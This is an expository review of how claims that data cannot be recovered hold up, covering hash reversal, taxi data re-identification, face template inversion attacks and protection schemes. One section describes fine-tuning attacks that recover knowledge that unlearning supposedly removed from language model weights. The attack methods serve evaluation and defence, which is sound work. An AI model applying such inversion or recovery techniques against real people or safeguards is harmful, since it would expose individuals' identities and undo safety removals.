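# How well claims that information cannot be recovered hold up under attack

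## What a claim that information cannot be recovered has to specify

An irrecoverability claim is a statement that a given attacker cannot get specified information back from what someone has released or kept. An attacker is anyone who tries to get the information back, including thieves, curious employees and academics checking the claim. Organisations make these claims when they want to keep using data, or publish it, without exposing the people or secrets in it. A bank that recognises customers by face may store a list of numbers instead of a photograph and say that nobody can rebuild the face from the list. A hospital removes names from patient records before sharing them, a court blacks out a witness's address, and an AI developer alters a trained model and reports that the model no longer contains the knowledge of how to make a weapon.

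The law gives such claims weight while leaving much of their meaning open. As Reardon, Egelman and colleagues (2026), in *Anonymity, Consent, And Other Noble Lies*, point out, California's privacy act treats data as deidentified only if it "cannot reasonably be used to infer information about" a particular consumer, and the federal rule for health records also turns on what is reasonable. But a neighbour with a search engine and an intelligence agency with a data centre will get different things out of the same file. A claim that someone can test has five blanks, all of them filled:

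- which information the attacker must not get;
- what object the attacker holds, such as a database, a document or a copy of the model;
- what side knowledge the attacker has, meaning anything they know or can look up apart from that object;
- what access and budget they have, in queries, computing time, money and skill;
- what counts as recovery: the exact value, a good guess, or a link to the right person.

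A claim that information cannot be recovered has to specify what the attacker knows, what resources the attacker has and what counts as recovery. If it leaves out any of these, no experiment can refute it, because the person making the claim can always reply that a successful attack fell outside the conditions they had in mind.

### A phone number and its hash

Many companies replace a phone number with its cryptographic hash, a random-looking string that a public mathematical function computes from the number. The same number always gives the same string. The function is also one-way. Ed Felten, the US Federal Trade Commission's technologist, wrote in a 2012 post for the agency that, as far as anyone knows, running the function backwards is not feasible. Companies claim on this basis that a hashed number is anonymous.

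An attacker can run the function forwards, though. Most North American phone numbers consist of a one and ten more digits, which leaves at most 10 billion candidates. The attacker hashes each candidate until one matches. At a billion hashes a second, hashing all of them takes ten seconds. Someone with many hashes to reverse can hash every candidate once and store the results. Reardon and colleagues built the whole table, which has ten billion entries of 42 bytes each, or about 420 gigabytes.

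Some messaging apps find a new user's friends by uploading hashes of the phone numbers in the user's address book. *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers* (Hagen, Weinert and colleagues, 2022) reports how quickly an attacker who holds those hashes can recover the numbers. The attacker might be the company that runs the app, an insider, an intruder on its servers or a government agency that compels it to hand over data. Each needs little beyond the hashes and public information on how countries assign numbers. The researchers used that information to cut the world's possible mobile numbers to 118 billion. One consumer graphics card computed about a billion hashes a second for SHA-256, a hash function in common use, and peaked at ten billion for the older SHA-1. It went through all 118 billion numbers in between 37 seconds and five minutes, depending on the function and on how many hashes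 it had to match.

The same experiments show how easily a tester can overestimate the computing time an attacker needs. With a different cracking program in its most obvious mode, the sweep on that card took 20 hours, because the program spent nearly all its time handing out small batches of work. A tester who stopped there would have made an estimate about a thousand times too high. A successful attack therefore sets only an upper limit on the time recovery takes.

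Companies have tried to repair hashing in several ways. One is to add a salt, a random string that is hashed along with the number and makes a ready-made table useless. But the salt is normally stored next to the hash, so a thief gets both and needs another ten seconds for each number. Applying the function a million times over raises that time to ten million seconds, which is nearly four months on one card but little more than a day on a hundred. Adding a secret works better. Felten told readers in the comments that a hash of the number together with a well-chosen secret is inscrutable to anyone who lacks the secret. A claim that relies on this has to specify who holds the secret.

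Another reader asked under Felten's post whether hashing email addresses, which vary in length, would make them nearly anonymous. Reardon and colleagues have since tested this on more than six million hashed addresses from four data brokers. They reversed more than half using only tables of made-up but typical addresses, 88% using 1.7 billion real addresses from data breaches, and 97% using password-cracking techniques. The hashes were the same each time, so the differences come entirely from side knowledge and effort. Sometimes an attacker needs neither. The dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster printed a sample hash in its privacy policy to show how its partners anonymise addresses, and the researchers reversed it on their first guess.

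Some attackers don't need the original number or address. In July 2024, the FTC warned that a company can use a hash to follow one person over time, even if it never learns their name. A hash made with a well-kept secret can pass a test that defines recovery as learning the digits, but no consistent label can pass one that defines it as recognising the same person again.

A claim that information cannot be recovered has to specify what else the recipient knows. This was disputed in a lawsuit in which a viewer accused Disney of sending Adobe the hashed serial numbers of streaming devices along with what people watched on them. Disney answered that there was no basis for saying Adobe could link those numbers to people. Reardon and colleagues compare that answer with Adobe's marketing, in which the company offers to help clients "get to know the people behind the devices". The judge dismissed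 the suit over the definition of personally identifiable information, which such a claim also has to specify.

### The New York taxi records

In 2014 New York's Taxi and Limousine Commission released records of more than 173 million taxi trips in response to a freedom of information request. Each record gave the times and coordinates of pickup and dropoff. The commission had replaced the driver's licence number and the cab's medallion number with hashes. Vijay Pandurangan, a software developer, looked into one driver who seemed to be doing an impossible amount of business and recognised the driver's hash as the MD5 hash of the single character 0. The busy driver was a data error, but Pandurangan could now tell that the commission had used MD5 to make the other hashes too.

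Licence numbers in New York have six digits, or seven starting with a 5, which Pandurangan put at about 3 million possibilities. Medallion numbers follow three patterns of letters and digits that allow about 18.3 million combinations, though his formula slightly overcounts them at 19 million. (Reardon and colleagues print 19,000, which must be a slip, since the shortest pattern alone allows 26,000.) Pandurangan hashed all the candidates, some 22 million by his count, in under two minutes. He then used about ten rented computers to restore the real numbers throughout the dataset within an hour. Public registers link the licence numbers to drivers' names, so anyone could then work out what a driver earned.

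Pandurangan suggested replacing each identifier with a random number instead, which would have made guessing useless but would not have hidden the cabs. Douriez and colleagues (2016), in *Anonymizing NYC Taxi Data*, simulated an adversary who matches the trips against an outside record of which medallion was where and when. The attack re-identified over 91% of the cabs even with perfect pseudonyms. The outside record was also simulated, so a real adversary's success would depend on how much of such a record they could collect. The data also exposed passengers, although it never mentioned them. Narayanan, Huey and Felten (2015), in *A Precautionary Approach to Big Data Privacy*, give the example of a stalker who sees someone get into a cab and can then look up where the trip ended.

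### Still there, recomputed or inferred

The taxi release failed in two ways that call for different remedies. Pandurangan recomputed the identifiers from their hashes, and using random numbers instead would have prevented that. The adversary in the simulation inferred the identifiers from outside knowledge of times and places. No treatment of the identifiers can prevent this, because the leak comes from the time and place columns, which make the data useful. A claim can also fail because the information was never removed, as when someone draws a black box over a line in an electronic document but leaves the text underneath.

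An analyst can infer something about a person without identifying that person's record. Narayanan and colleagues imagine an analyst who can narrow Alice's entry in a medical database to one of ten. If nine of the ten show liver cancer, the analyst has learned that Alice probably has it.

An attacker's raw success rate means little until a tester subtracts the baseline, which is how often the attacker would succeed without the released object, by guessing or using outside knowledge alone. For a phone number the baseline is tiny, one in ten billion for a blind guess. Meta's advertising tools also hash a customer's gender, recorded as the letter m or f. An attacker who compares that hash with the two possible hashes is right every time, but a random guess would be right about half the time, so the release accounts for only the other half of the attacker's success.

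### Proof, reduction and track record

A claim that information cannot be recovered may rest on a proof, a reduction to a stated assumption, or a record of failed attacks.

Suppose a company replaces every phone number with a random token and destroys the list that connects the two. It can then prove that a token reveals nothing about the digits it replaced, however much computing power an attacker has, because every number was equally likely to get that token. But the proof doesn't cover the call times in the next column. The taxi data would have leaked through this kind of unprotected column even after the repair.

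The claim that information cannot be recovered from a hash with a secret key has conditional support. A cryptographer argues that anyone who learns more from the hash than they could by guessing must have either obtained the key or found a way to break the function. This argument, called a reduction, turns a broad question about privacy into a narrower one about a key and a function that many people have studied. The assumption that the function is secure usually rests on a track record, because capable people have tried to break it for years and failed. Felten's "as far as anyone knows" is a statement of this sort.

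Track records vary widely in quality. Narayanan and colleagues give reasons to expect that datasets anonymised by ad hoc means will have misleadingly clean ones. Journals publish re-identifications that use new methods, bloggers write up those of well-known datasets, and criminals don't report theirs. The record also goes out of date, because nobody can take back released data and the outside information that attackers can combine with it keeps growing. Narayanan and colleagues call the resulting risk unknowable and would put the burden of proof on whoever releases the data.

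A failed attack is also weak evidence that information cannot be recovered if the attacker did not understand the defence. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. Pandurangan knew that the codes came from MD5 and what a medallion number looks like. Someone who knew neither and hashed random strings would have recovered nothing and might have concluded that the data was safe.

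### Information inside a model

With AI systems, it is harder to see what an object contains. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network computes from an input such as a photograph or a sentence, so that similar inputs get similar lists. Face recognition systems store one for each enrolled person, called a face template, and compare new photographs against it. Biometrics specialists long believed that nobody could turn a stored template back into a likeness. *Reversing the Irreversible* (Gomez-Barrero and Galbally, 2024) traces the first doubts to 2001 and cites a 2003 analysis which noted that a reconstruction is often good enough for misuse if the system accepts it. By that standard, recovery does not require a good likeness.

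A language model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. What the model retains from its training text is spread across these weights, so developers can't remove information by deleting a row, as they could in a database. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of chosen examples, which changes the weights a little. Developers use it to stop a model from giving certain answers, and attackers can use it to make the model give those answers again.

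So when a model stops answering, the information may be hidden, meaning still in the weights but hard to elicit, or removed, meaning not there to elicit. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the difference an exact form. Take a fact that nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 and not 1949. Had the true year been 1949, the training text would have been different and so would the trained weights. If a procedure really removes the fact, the weights it leaves behind should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. Write Y for the answer, θ for the trained weights and U for the procedure. Removal then means

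I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

A hashed phone number does not meet this definition of removal, because for practical purposes the hash determines the number, and the only protection is the computing time needed to find it. To claim that information has been removed is in effect to claim that an attacker with an unlimited budget could not recover it, whereas a claim that information is well hidden has to specify the budget it would withstand. Deeb and Roger concede that safety may not always require removal, and that making information hard enough to reach could be sufficient. They prefer removal as the target because testers tend to overestimate how hard the information is to reach.

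Testers can't change a historical fact such as a founding year, so they attack the model and compare the result with that of a clean control, a comparable model that never saw the information. Deeb and Roger invented a set of people with random birth years. Their attack fine-tunes a model on some of the birth years and then asks multiple-choice questions about the others. On a model that had never seen any of them, their highest score was 31.2%. Blind guessing among four options gives 25%, and the difference is probably luck, since they took the highest score and the question set was small. The control score is still the better baseline, because a model that scores 31% after unlearning would appear to retain information if compared with 25%, even though a model that never saw the birth years can score just as high.

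A score well above the control is strong evidence that the weights still hold the facts. A score about the same as the control's is weaker evidence that the facts are gone because, as Deeb and Roger note, a procedure that hid each fact in a separate part of the network might defeat their attack without removing any facts.

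## Turning a stored face template back into a face

A face recognition system turns a photograph into a template, typically a list of 512 numbers. When someone claims to be an enrolled person, the system scores how similar the template of their new photograph is to the stored one, and accepts them if the score is above a threshold. At any practical threshold, it also accepts a few strangers. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts, and operators set it by moving the threshold. Gomez-Barrero and Galbally give 0.1%, 0.05% and 0.01% as typical rates for low, medium and high security.

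Some governments now push organisations to store templates rather than face images. *LBFTI* (Shen, Gan and Xia, 2026) cites Chinese rules, in force since June 2025, that forbid storing raw face images unless the law requires it or the person separately consents, and call for storing features instead. How much this protects people depends on what a thief can do with the features.

### How the belief in irreversibility fell

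Fingerprints were the first counterexample to the old belief that templates can't be turned back into images. Hill, who raised the first doubts in 2001, rebuilt fingerprint images from templates that recorded little more than the points where ridges end or split. He needed to know only the storage format. In a test with 110 people, the system matched every rebuilt print to the right person. Other researchers later showed that an attacker can use such images to make gummy fingers and present them to a sensor.

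In the early attacks, the attacker altered an artificial face a little at a time and kept the changes that raised the system's similarity score. An industry group, the BioAPI Consortium, recommended that systems report only coarsely rounded scores, so that small improvements would not show. This stops many such attacks, but one got around it by adjusting each quarter of the face separately.

The international standard on protecting biometric information, ISO/IEC 24745, now requires irreversibility. Gomez-Barrero and Galbally explain that someone who steals a protected template, along with any helper data stored beside it, must not be able to rebuild a sample that matches the person's real one. The standard also requires unlinkability, which means that nobody can tell that templates in two databases belong to the same person. Its third requirement is renewability, which means that the operator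 can cancel a stolen template and issue a different one from the same face, since people cannot change their faces like passwords.

These requirements are meant for templates that an operator has transformed or encrypted. An ordinary template fails the last two, because two companies that use the same recognition model will store similar lists for the same customer, and enrolling the customer again after a theft produces another similar list. Experiments must determine whether an ordinary template is irreversible. The definition counts a sample as recovered if it matches, but does not specify whose system must accept it, at what FMR, or how much the attacker may know and spend.

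### Searching for a face, or training a network to draw one

Most recent attacks rely on a face generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic photograph of a person who doesn't exist. An attacker can search the generator's inputs for a face whose template lies as close as possible to the stolen one:

z* = argmin_z d(F(G(z)), t)

Here t is the stolen template, G(z) is the face the generator makes from input z, F is the recognition model that computes a template from that face, and d is the distance between two templates. *Reconstruct Face from Features Using GAN Generator as a Distribution Constraint* (2022) solves this with a genetic algorithm. The attacker starts with a batch of random inputs, computes the template of each resulting face, keeps the inputs whose templates are closest to t, then mixes and varies them to make the next batch. Searching the generator's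 inputs instead of raw pixels keeps the result looking like a face.

The search needs no training data, but the attacker has to run the recognition model on every candidate. *CLIP-FTI* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) puts this at hundreds of runs for each rebuilt face, and one team in 2021 tested its method on only 20 faces because the search was so slow.

The other route is to train a network that maps templates straight to images. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2023), in *Face Reconstruction from Facial Templates*, started from 70,000 internet photographs without names and computed a template for each. They then trained a small network to translate a template into the internal code from which StyleGAN3, a widely used generator, draws a face. If x is the template of a photograph I, and R(x) is the face that the system rebuilds from it, the training minimises the average of

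‖I − R(x)‖² + ‖F(I) − F(R(x))‖²

The first term compares pixels and the second compares templates. A separate training objective keeps the codes within the range that StyleGAN3 turns into plausible faces. The trained network processes each new template in a single pass. The attacker doesn't need photographs of the victims, and *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) lists artificially generated faces as an alternative to public ones.

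The search needs only black-box access to the recognition model, meaning the attacker can submit images and read their templates. Training on the second term normally requires access to the model's internal workings (white-box access). Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel avoided this requirement by computing that term with a different recognition model of their own.

### How testers score a rebuilt face

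Testers submit the rebuilt faces to a recognition system and count how many it accepts. The baseline is the system's false match rate (FMR). At an FMR of 0.1%, an attacker who submits a random stranger's face gets in about once in a thousand tries. Gomez-Barrero and Galbally propose counting an attack as successful if any one of several rebuilt faces gets in. Those extra tries raise the baseline, to closer to 0.5% with five faces.

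A success rate without an FMR can therefore mislead. *Template Inversion Attack using Synthetic Face Images against Real Face Recognition Systems* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel) reports that in one test of ArcFace, a recognition model used in most of this research, an FMR of 0.1% corresponds to a similarity score of 0.24. The paper's sample rebuilt faces score about 0.7. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) counts any ArcFace score of 0.105 or higher as a success, the threshold where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally common on its validation data. An attack could look much stronger under this lower threshold.

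Testers also choose which photograph the rebuilt face has to match and which recognition model does the judging. This gives four scenarios, which Gomez-Barrero and Galbally put in rising order of the risk that a success would reveal:

1. The same photograph that produced the template, and the same model. A thief tries to get into the service that lost the template.
2. A different photograph of the person, and the same model. The thief tries another service that runs the same software.
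3. The same photograph, and a different model.
4. A different photograph and a different model. The thief tries an unrelated service where the person is also enrolled.

Their worked example is an attack on iris templates with five tries for each eye. At a false match rate of 0.1%, it succeeded in 100%, 98.7%, 96.2% and 92.8% of cases across the four. Attacks on face templates don't always succeed as often.

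### Passing the machine and resembling the person

A recognition model learns to produce similar templates from every photograph of the same person, so it has to disregard hairstyle, lighting and many of the effects of age. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel mapped which parts of their rebuilt faces produced the match. The area around the eyes usually mattered most, and the nose and lips also mattered. Hair, texture and whether the face was thin or full often made little difference, so a rebuilt face can get these wrong and still match. Shen and colleagues show examples, from two earlier methods, of rebuilt faces that match even though their features visibly differ from the originals.

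A rebuilt face can also be close to the original in pixels and still fail to match. When Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel trained their network to match pixels alone, ArcFace accepted 0.07% of the rebuilt faces at an FMR of 0.1%, no better than chance. Training it to match templates as well raised this to 86.8%. In *GMoE-FTI*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran their own attack and CLIP-FTI on templates from a recognition model that CLIP-FTI had not been trained on. CLIP-FTI's faces were closer to the originals in the pixels around the eyes, nose and mouth, yet only 0.08% of them passed, against 99% for their own attack. An average face would probably produce this pattern, since its pixels are never very far from anyone's. Pixel distance only roughly reflects how alike two faces look to people, but it clearly does not predict whether they match.

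If a bank says that a stolen template will not let a thief into a customer's account, a rebuilt face that passes the bank's system disproves this, even if people wouldn't recognise the customer in it. A clinic might instead say that a leaked database will not show what its patients look like. A good likeness would disprove that, even if every recognition system rejected it. An attacker who can run the recognition model could also test a claim that nobody can identify the patients, without rebuilding a face, by computing templates from public photographs and looking for the closest match.

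Tests with human judges are rarer and easier to get wrong. Shen and colleagues collected 156 valid questionnaires in which people saw a rebuilt face and picked the original from four photographs. Respondents were right 91.8% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. But the three wrong options were random people from the same collection, so respondents could often have identified the original by sex, skin colour or rough age alone. Wrong options that matched the original on all three would have better tested whether the face was recognisable.

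### Three recent attacks

*Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model* (Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel, November 2024) introduced a version of the attack that needs much less computation. Other researchers had already trained a large generator, Arc2Face, on 42 million images to draw faces from the templates of one recognition model. The new attack adds a single linear layer that converts another model's templates into the kind Arc2Face takes as input. To train the layer, the attacker runs photographs through both models and compares the templates, so black-box access is enough. With 500 photographs, training took a third of a second on one graphics card, and ArcFace then accepted 89% of the rebuilt faces.

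That figure is for LFW, a benchmark of 13,233 internet photographs of 5,749 people, at an FMR of 0.1%. With the full training set the rate rose to 95.7%. It was 100% on MOBIO, a set of pictures of 150 people taken with mobile devices, and 86.4% on AgeDB, which shows 568 famous people at different ages. All these results are from the first and easiest scenario.

The more accurate recognition models tended to be more vulnerable. Even the least accurate of the six tested accepted 67% of the rebuilt faces on LFW, but only 58% of pairs of photographs of the same person. Rebuilt faces can be accepted more often than real photographs because the tester compares each one with the template it was built from.

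Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues also ran older attacks against ArcFace on AgeDB at the same false match rate. The best version of a 2018 attack succeeded 13% of the time, the genetic search 59% and the new attack 86%. The templates were equally reversible in all three cases, so a company that had relied on the 2018 attack would have badly underestimated the risk.

In December 2025, Dai and colleagues described an attack that adds general knowledge about faces. It uses the template to predict features of the person's eyes, nose and mouth, as represented in CLIP, a model that relates images to written descriptions. The generator then receives both the prediction and the template. The attackers had black-box access to ArcFace and used another model, ElasticFace, for training. On LFW at an FMR of 0.1%, 99.4% of the rebuilt faces matched the original photograph and 81.7% matched a different photograph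 of the same person, though the latter figure is 72% in another table in the paper.

The attack succeeded much less often when the attackers tested faces rebuilt from ArcFace templates of AgeDB photographs against other models. The success rate was 68% against ElasticFace but 9.8%, 2.0% and 1.3% against three others. The 2024 attack had reached 68% and 74% against the first two of those three, also starting from ArcFace templates and using the same photographs and FMR, so the low figures can't be taken as a property of the templates.

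In April 2026 Shen and colleagues published an attack that draws the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and skin with separate networks and then merges them into a face. They report all four scenarios for ArcFace templates at an FMR of 0.1%:

| Photograph to match | Model that judges | Success on LFW | Success on AgeDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | ArcFace | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Different | ArcFace | 95.1% | 33.0% |
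| Same | ElasticFace | 99.4% | 85.7% |
| Different | ElasticFace | 94.1% | 24.9% |

When each rebuilt face is compared with its original photograph (first row), the attack is nearly perfect on both benchmarks. On AgeDB, two thirds of the rebuilt faces fail to match a different photograph of the same person, which may show them at a very different age. Ageing alone doesn't explain this, because in the 2024 tests ArcFace matched 98% of genuine AgeDB pairs at the same FMR. The rebuilt faces seem to resemble the original photograph more than the person's general appearance.

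The attacker also seems to have more access than Shen and colleagues describe. They call the attack black-box and rule out any use of the model's gradients, the internal signals that guide training. But their training compares templates from the original and rebuilt faces, and they list ArcFace as the model that computes those templates. Training on such a comparison ordinarily requires ArcFace's gradients. The ArcFace rows are therefore better read as showing what an attacker with a full copy of the model can do.

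### Benchmark photographs and a known model

These experiments are easier for the attacker than a real break-in. The researchers usually feed the rebuilt image directly into the recognition model, whereas a thief may have to get it past a camera and any checks for a live person. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel have also replayed rebuilt faces digitally to real systems and report that those systems were vulnerable. LFW and the pictures used to train most of the attacks come from the internet, and results may differ for images from a border gate or a cheap door camera. There are also differences between groups that averages don't show. In their 2023 work, the same two researchers saw failures concentrated among elderly and dark-skinned people, which they attribute to biases in the data used to train the recognition model, the generator and their own network.

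A more serious objection is that the attacker nearly always knows which recognition model made the template. Shen and colleagues tested attacks without that knowledge. When they ran four earlier attacks, all trained on ArcFace, on templates from other models, success at an FMR of 0.1% fell to around 0.1%, the baseline. Their own attack combines five networks, each trained on templates from a different model, and weights them according to which of the five models' templates the stolen one most resembles. On LFW, with templates from seven models not used in its training, the reconstructed face matched the original photograph 25% to 37% of the time and a different photograph of the same person 15% to 17% of the time.

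That result is surprising because two recognition models generally encode faces in unrelated ways, even when trained with the same method. Each of the five networks also did little better than chance on unfamiliar templates when used alone. Another group should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact figures.

The chance-level results for the older attacks are weak evidence of irreversibility, because those attacks were built for a different model. The results show that the identity of the model can act as a secret, much as a key does for a hashed phone number. That secret is hard to keep, because anyone who can run the vendor's software and read its templates can produce the 500 examples that the 2024 attack needs. An operator who stores ordinary templates from a widely available model has no good basis for calling them irreversible. An operator who relies on a private model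 has to specify who can run it and whether any of those people can see its templates.

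## Testing face templates that were transformed or encrypted to prevent inversion

Attackers can turn ordinary templates back into faces, so some operators transform or encrypt each template before storing it, and compare templates in that protected form. Both methods usually use a key. Encryption protects a template only while the key stays secret, but the designers of some transforms claim that a thief who has the stored template, the key and a full description of the method still can't recover the original template. ISO/IEC 30136, the standard for testing template protection, calls the assumption that an attacker has all of this the full-disclosure model.

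That promise is attractive where keys are hard to keep secure. Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026) describe a project to identify recipients of humanitarian aid by face in *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect*. They chose a transform called PolyProtect over encryption, partly because nobody could guarantee that the decryption key would be stored safely in a volatile setting.

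### PolyProtect and its missing equations

Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel (2021), in *Towards Protecting Face Embeddings in Mobile Face Verification Scenarios*, introduced PolyProtect. They complained that designers of earlier methods tended to assume irreversibility or to estimate it only in theory. Their method replaces five consecutive template entries, v₁ to v₅, with a single number:

p₁ = c₁v₁^e₁ + c₂v₂^e₂ + c₃v₃^e₃ + c₄v₄^e₄ + c₅v₅^e₅

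The coefficients c are different whole numbers between −50 and 50, excluding zero. The exponents e are the numbers 1 to 5 in random order. Together they form the key, and each enrolled person gets their own. One person's key might give

p₁ = 12v₁³ − 31v₂ + 7v₃⁵ + 44v₄² − 5v₅⁴

The same key then turns the next five entries into p₂, and so on. The operator can let neighbouring groups share up to four entries, and the number shared is called the overlap. A larger overlap produces a longer protected template, which improves recognition but gives an attacker more values to work with.

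The original argument for irreversibility starts by counting equations. With an overlap of 0, a template of 512 entries becomes 103 numbers, so an attacker who knows the key has 103 equations in 512 unknowns. Infinitely many templates would satisfy them, so there is no unique inverse. (The 2021 experiments used templates of 128 entries, which give 26 equations, but the argument is the same.) Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel added that no general formula solves polynomial equations of degree five or higher, so the attacker has to use a numerical solver, which starts from a guess and improves it step by step. They wrote that such solvers are prone to settling on a false solution.

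### False solutions that match

An incorrect solution may be enough for a thief if it is close enough to the original template to match. Many systems measure closeness by cosine similarity, which treats two lists of numbers as arrows and compares only their directions, giving 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. ArcFace's threshold of 0.24 allows an angle of up to 76 degrees, so a template can match while being wrong in most respects.

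The missing equations give little protection, as a rough calculation shows. If the operator scales a template of 512 entries to length one, a typical entry is about 0.04, and its higher powers are much smaller. In the example above, the term 31v₂ is then about 1.4, 44v₄² is less than 0.1, and the other three terms are almost zero. So p₁ is nearly −31v₂, and an attacker who knows the key can divide by −31 to estimate v₂ fairly well. The attacker can use the other 102 numbers in the same way to estimate every fifth entry. A list with those 103 entries roughly right and zeros everywhere else has a similarity of about √(103/512), or 0.45, to the true template.

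The solver in the 2021 work looked for a template whose protected version was as close as possible to the stolen one in Euclidean distance, which depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions. However, the researchers judged success by cosine distance, which depends only on direction. In May 2026 Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues tried a solver that minimised cosine distance instead. They protected the templates of 604 people with random keys, using two recognition models, and ran the solver ten times on each protected template from different starting guesses. At a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%, it found a matching template in 68.5% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, the photographs and the overlap, compared with a baseline of 0.1%. Cosine distance still did better when they ran the same solver with each distance in turn, so the gain came from the choice of distance rather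 than the change of software.

The missing equations did matter at a stricter threshold. At an FMR of 0.01%, the solver succeeded in 10.5% to 81.7% of runs with an overlap of 0, but in at least 97.5% with an overlap of 3.

The test favored the attacker. The researchers drew the starting guesses from statistics of the templates under attack, and they concede that a real thief would not have those statistics. They also used the easiest of the four scenarios, with the same photograph and the same model.

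### Keys chosen to defeat the solver

The researchers' repair is to test each key before accepting it. When someone enrols, the software draws a random key, protects the template with it and runs the cosine solver on the result. If the solver's answer matches, even at a threshold so loose that the system would accept 20% of strangers, the software discards the key and draws another. With an overlap of 3 and templates from a model called iResNet100, the software rejected 442 keys on average before it found a suitable one, which took half an hour per person. With an overlap of 4, it could not find suitable keys for everyone.

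At the recommended overlap of 3 and an FMR of 0.1%, the repair had these effects. A missed match is a genuine attempt that the system wrongly rejects.

| Model | Photographs | Inverted, random keys | Inverted, selected keys | Missed matches, random keys | Missed matches, selected keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iResNet100 | Studio | 98.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| iResNet100 | Phone | 99.6% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
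| iResNet100 | In-car infrared | 99.2% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| EdgeFace | Studio | 97.9% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| EdgeFace | Phone | 100% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| EdgeFace | In-car infrared | 99.2% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 8.5% |

No setting had an inversion rate above 4.4% with selected keys. Using selected keys raised the rate of missed matches more at smaller overlaps, in the worst case from 3.3% to 20.3%.

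The 4.4% is the share of solver runs that succeeded, though, and a customer will care how many people are affected. The test used ten runs for each of 70 people, so about 31 of the 700 runs succeeded. Those 31 could belong to as few as four people or as many as 31. A thief with time can run the solver again from a new guess, and may then have several candidate templates to try.

A more basic problem is that the researchers tested the keys with the same solver that had selected them. The results show that a key which defeats this solver once will usually defeat it again from other starting points, but they are much weaker evidence about other attacks. This matters because PolyProtect templates had already become markedly easier to invert when the solver was changed to minimise a different distance. In a footnote, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues define their "worst-case" attacker as the most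 powerful one discovered so far, and expect to revise this if someone finds a stronger attack. That definition is sensible for research, but a buyer who hears that templates are irreversible in the worst case will probably think the claim covers undiscovered attacks too.

A stronger attack might be to search through artificial faces, which works on ordinary templates. The only added step would be to protect each candidate's template with the stolen key before comparing it with the stolen template. Knowledge of what faces look like would make up for some of the missing equations. In *Breaking Template Protection*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel suggest such searches against systems that give each person a separate key. The 2026 tests of PolyProtect used only numerical solvers.

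### One key for everyone

Aid agencies also want to find people who register twice. Separate keys make this harder, because the same face protected with two keys gives two templates that look unrelated. Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026), in *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings*, found that about 90% of such pairs failed to match. This follow-up, from October 2026, therefore examined whether everyone in a database could share one key.

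With random shared keys, the cosine solver succeeded in 91.3% to 100% of runs at an FMR of 0.1%. When the researchers shared keys they had already selected for individuals, it succeeded in only 0.5% to 3.4% of runs. Selecting keys on lists of random numbers instead of faces lowered the rates to between 0.1% and 1.1%. When the researchers assembled new keys from coefficient and exponent pairs found in good keys, without running the solver on the new keys, inversion succeeded in 2.1% to 10.1% of runs.

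In the good keys, the coefficient for exponent 1 was always very small and the one for exponent 2 was always large. This fits the rough calculation above, in which the term with exponent 1 revealed the template. Squaring an entry hides its sign, and without the signs an attacker can't tell the template's direction. This is a plausible reason why the repair works, so the evidence for it isn't only that one solver failed. But the squares still carry information about the size of the entries, which a different attack might use.

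Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues conclude that a system can use shared keys "while guaranteeing protection of the underlying face data", but their experiments don't support a guarantee. Sharing a key also makes some attacks easier. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel trained a network to draw faces directly from protected templates, and point out that an attacker has to train a new network for each victim when keys are separate. One network would work on the whole database if everyone shared a key. A thief with the shared key could also still identify people by comparing photographs with the records, as with ordinary templates.

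### Attacks built for the defence

Test results for other transforms also depend heavily on whether the attack is adaptive. One method, PE-MIU, cuts a template into blocks and shuffles them to hide attributes such as sex. In *Reversing Deep Face Embeddings with Probable Privacy Protection*, Osorio-Roig, Gerlitz and colleagues (2023) fed the shuffled templates to a network that other researchers had trained on ordinary ones. At an FMR of 0.1%, between 0.08% and 23.9% of the rebuilt faces matched, with larger blocks giving higher rates. When the researchers moved only two blocks out of eight, up to 98% matched. They expect about 100% to match if the attacker knows the random seed used for the shuffle and can therefore undo it.

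At the largest block size, 128 entries, a template had only four blocks, which can be arranged in just 24 orders. An attacker who knew about the shuffling could rebuild a face from each order and submit all 24. The 23.9% is therefore a poor measure of how well this setting resists attack.

Fuzzy extractors, a more ambitious defence, treat a face somewhat like a password. They store a hash along with public helper data that corrects for small differences between photographs. In *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors*, Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena (2025) examined a randomised version of a published scheme, Facial-FE, whose helper data is the difference between the template and a randomly chosen point on a regular grid. The scheme looked fairly strong, because three existing attacks rebuilt a matching face only 0.8% to 5.5% of the time, compared with about 0.9% for a random stranger's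 face.

The random point hides only part of each template entry. Suppose an entry is 7.3, the grid consists of the whole numbers and the random point is 52. The helper data is the difference, 44.7. An attacker can round this to 45 and learn that the entry is 0.3 above a whole number, whichever point the system chose. Prabhakar and colleagues did the equivalent in 24 dimensions and trained an image generator on the remainders. Their attack, PIPE, succeeded 66.5% of the time on the same scheme.

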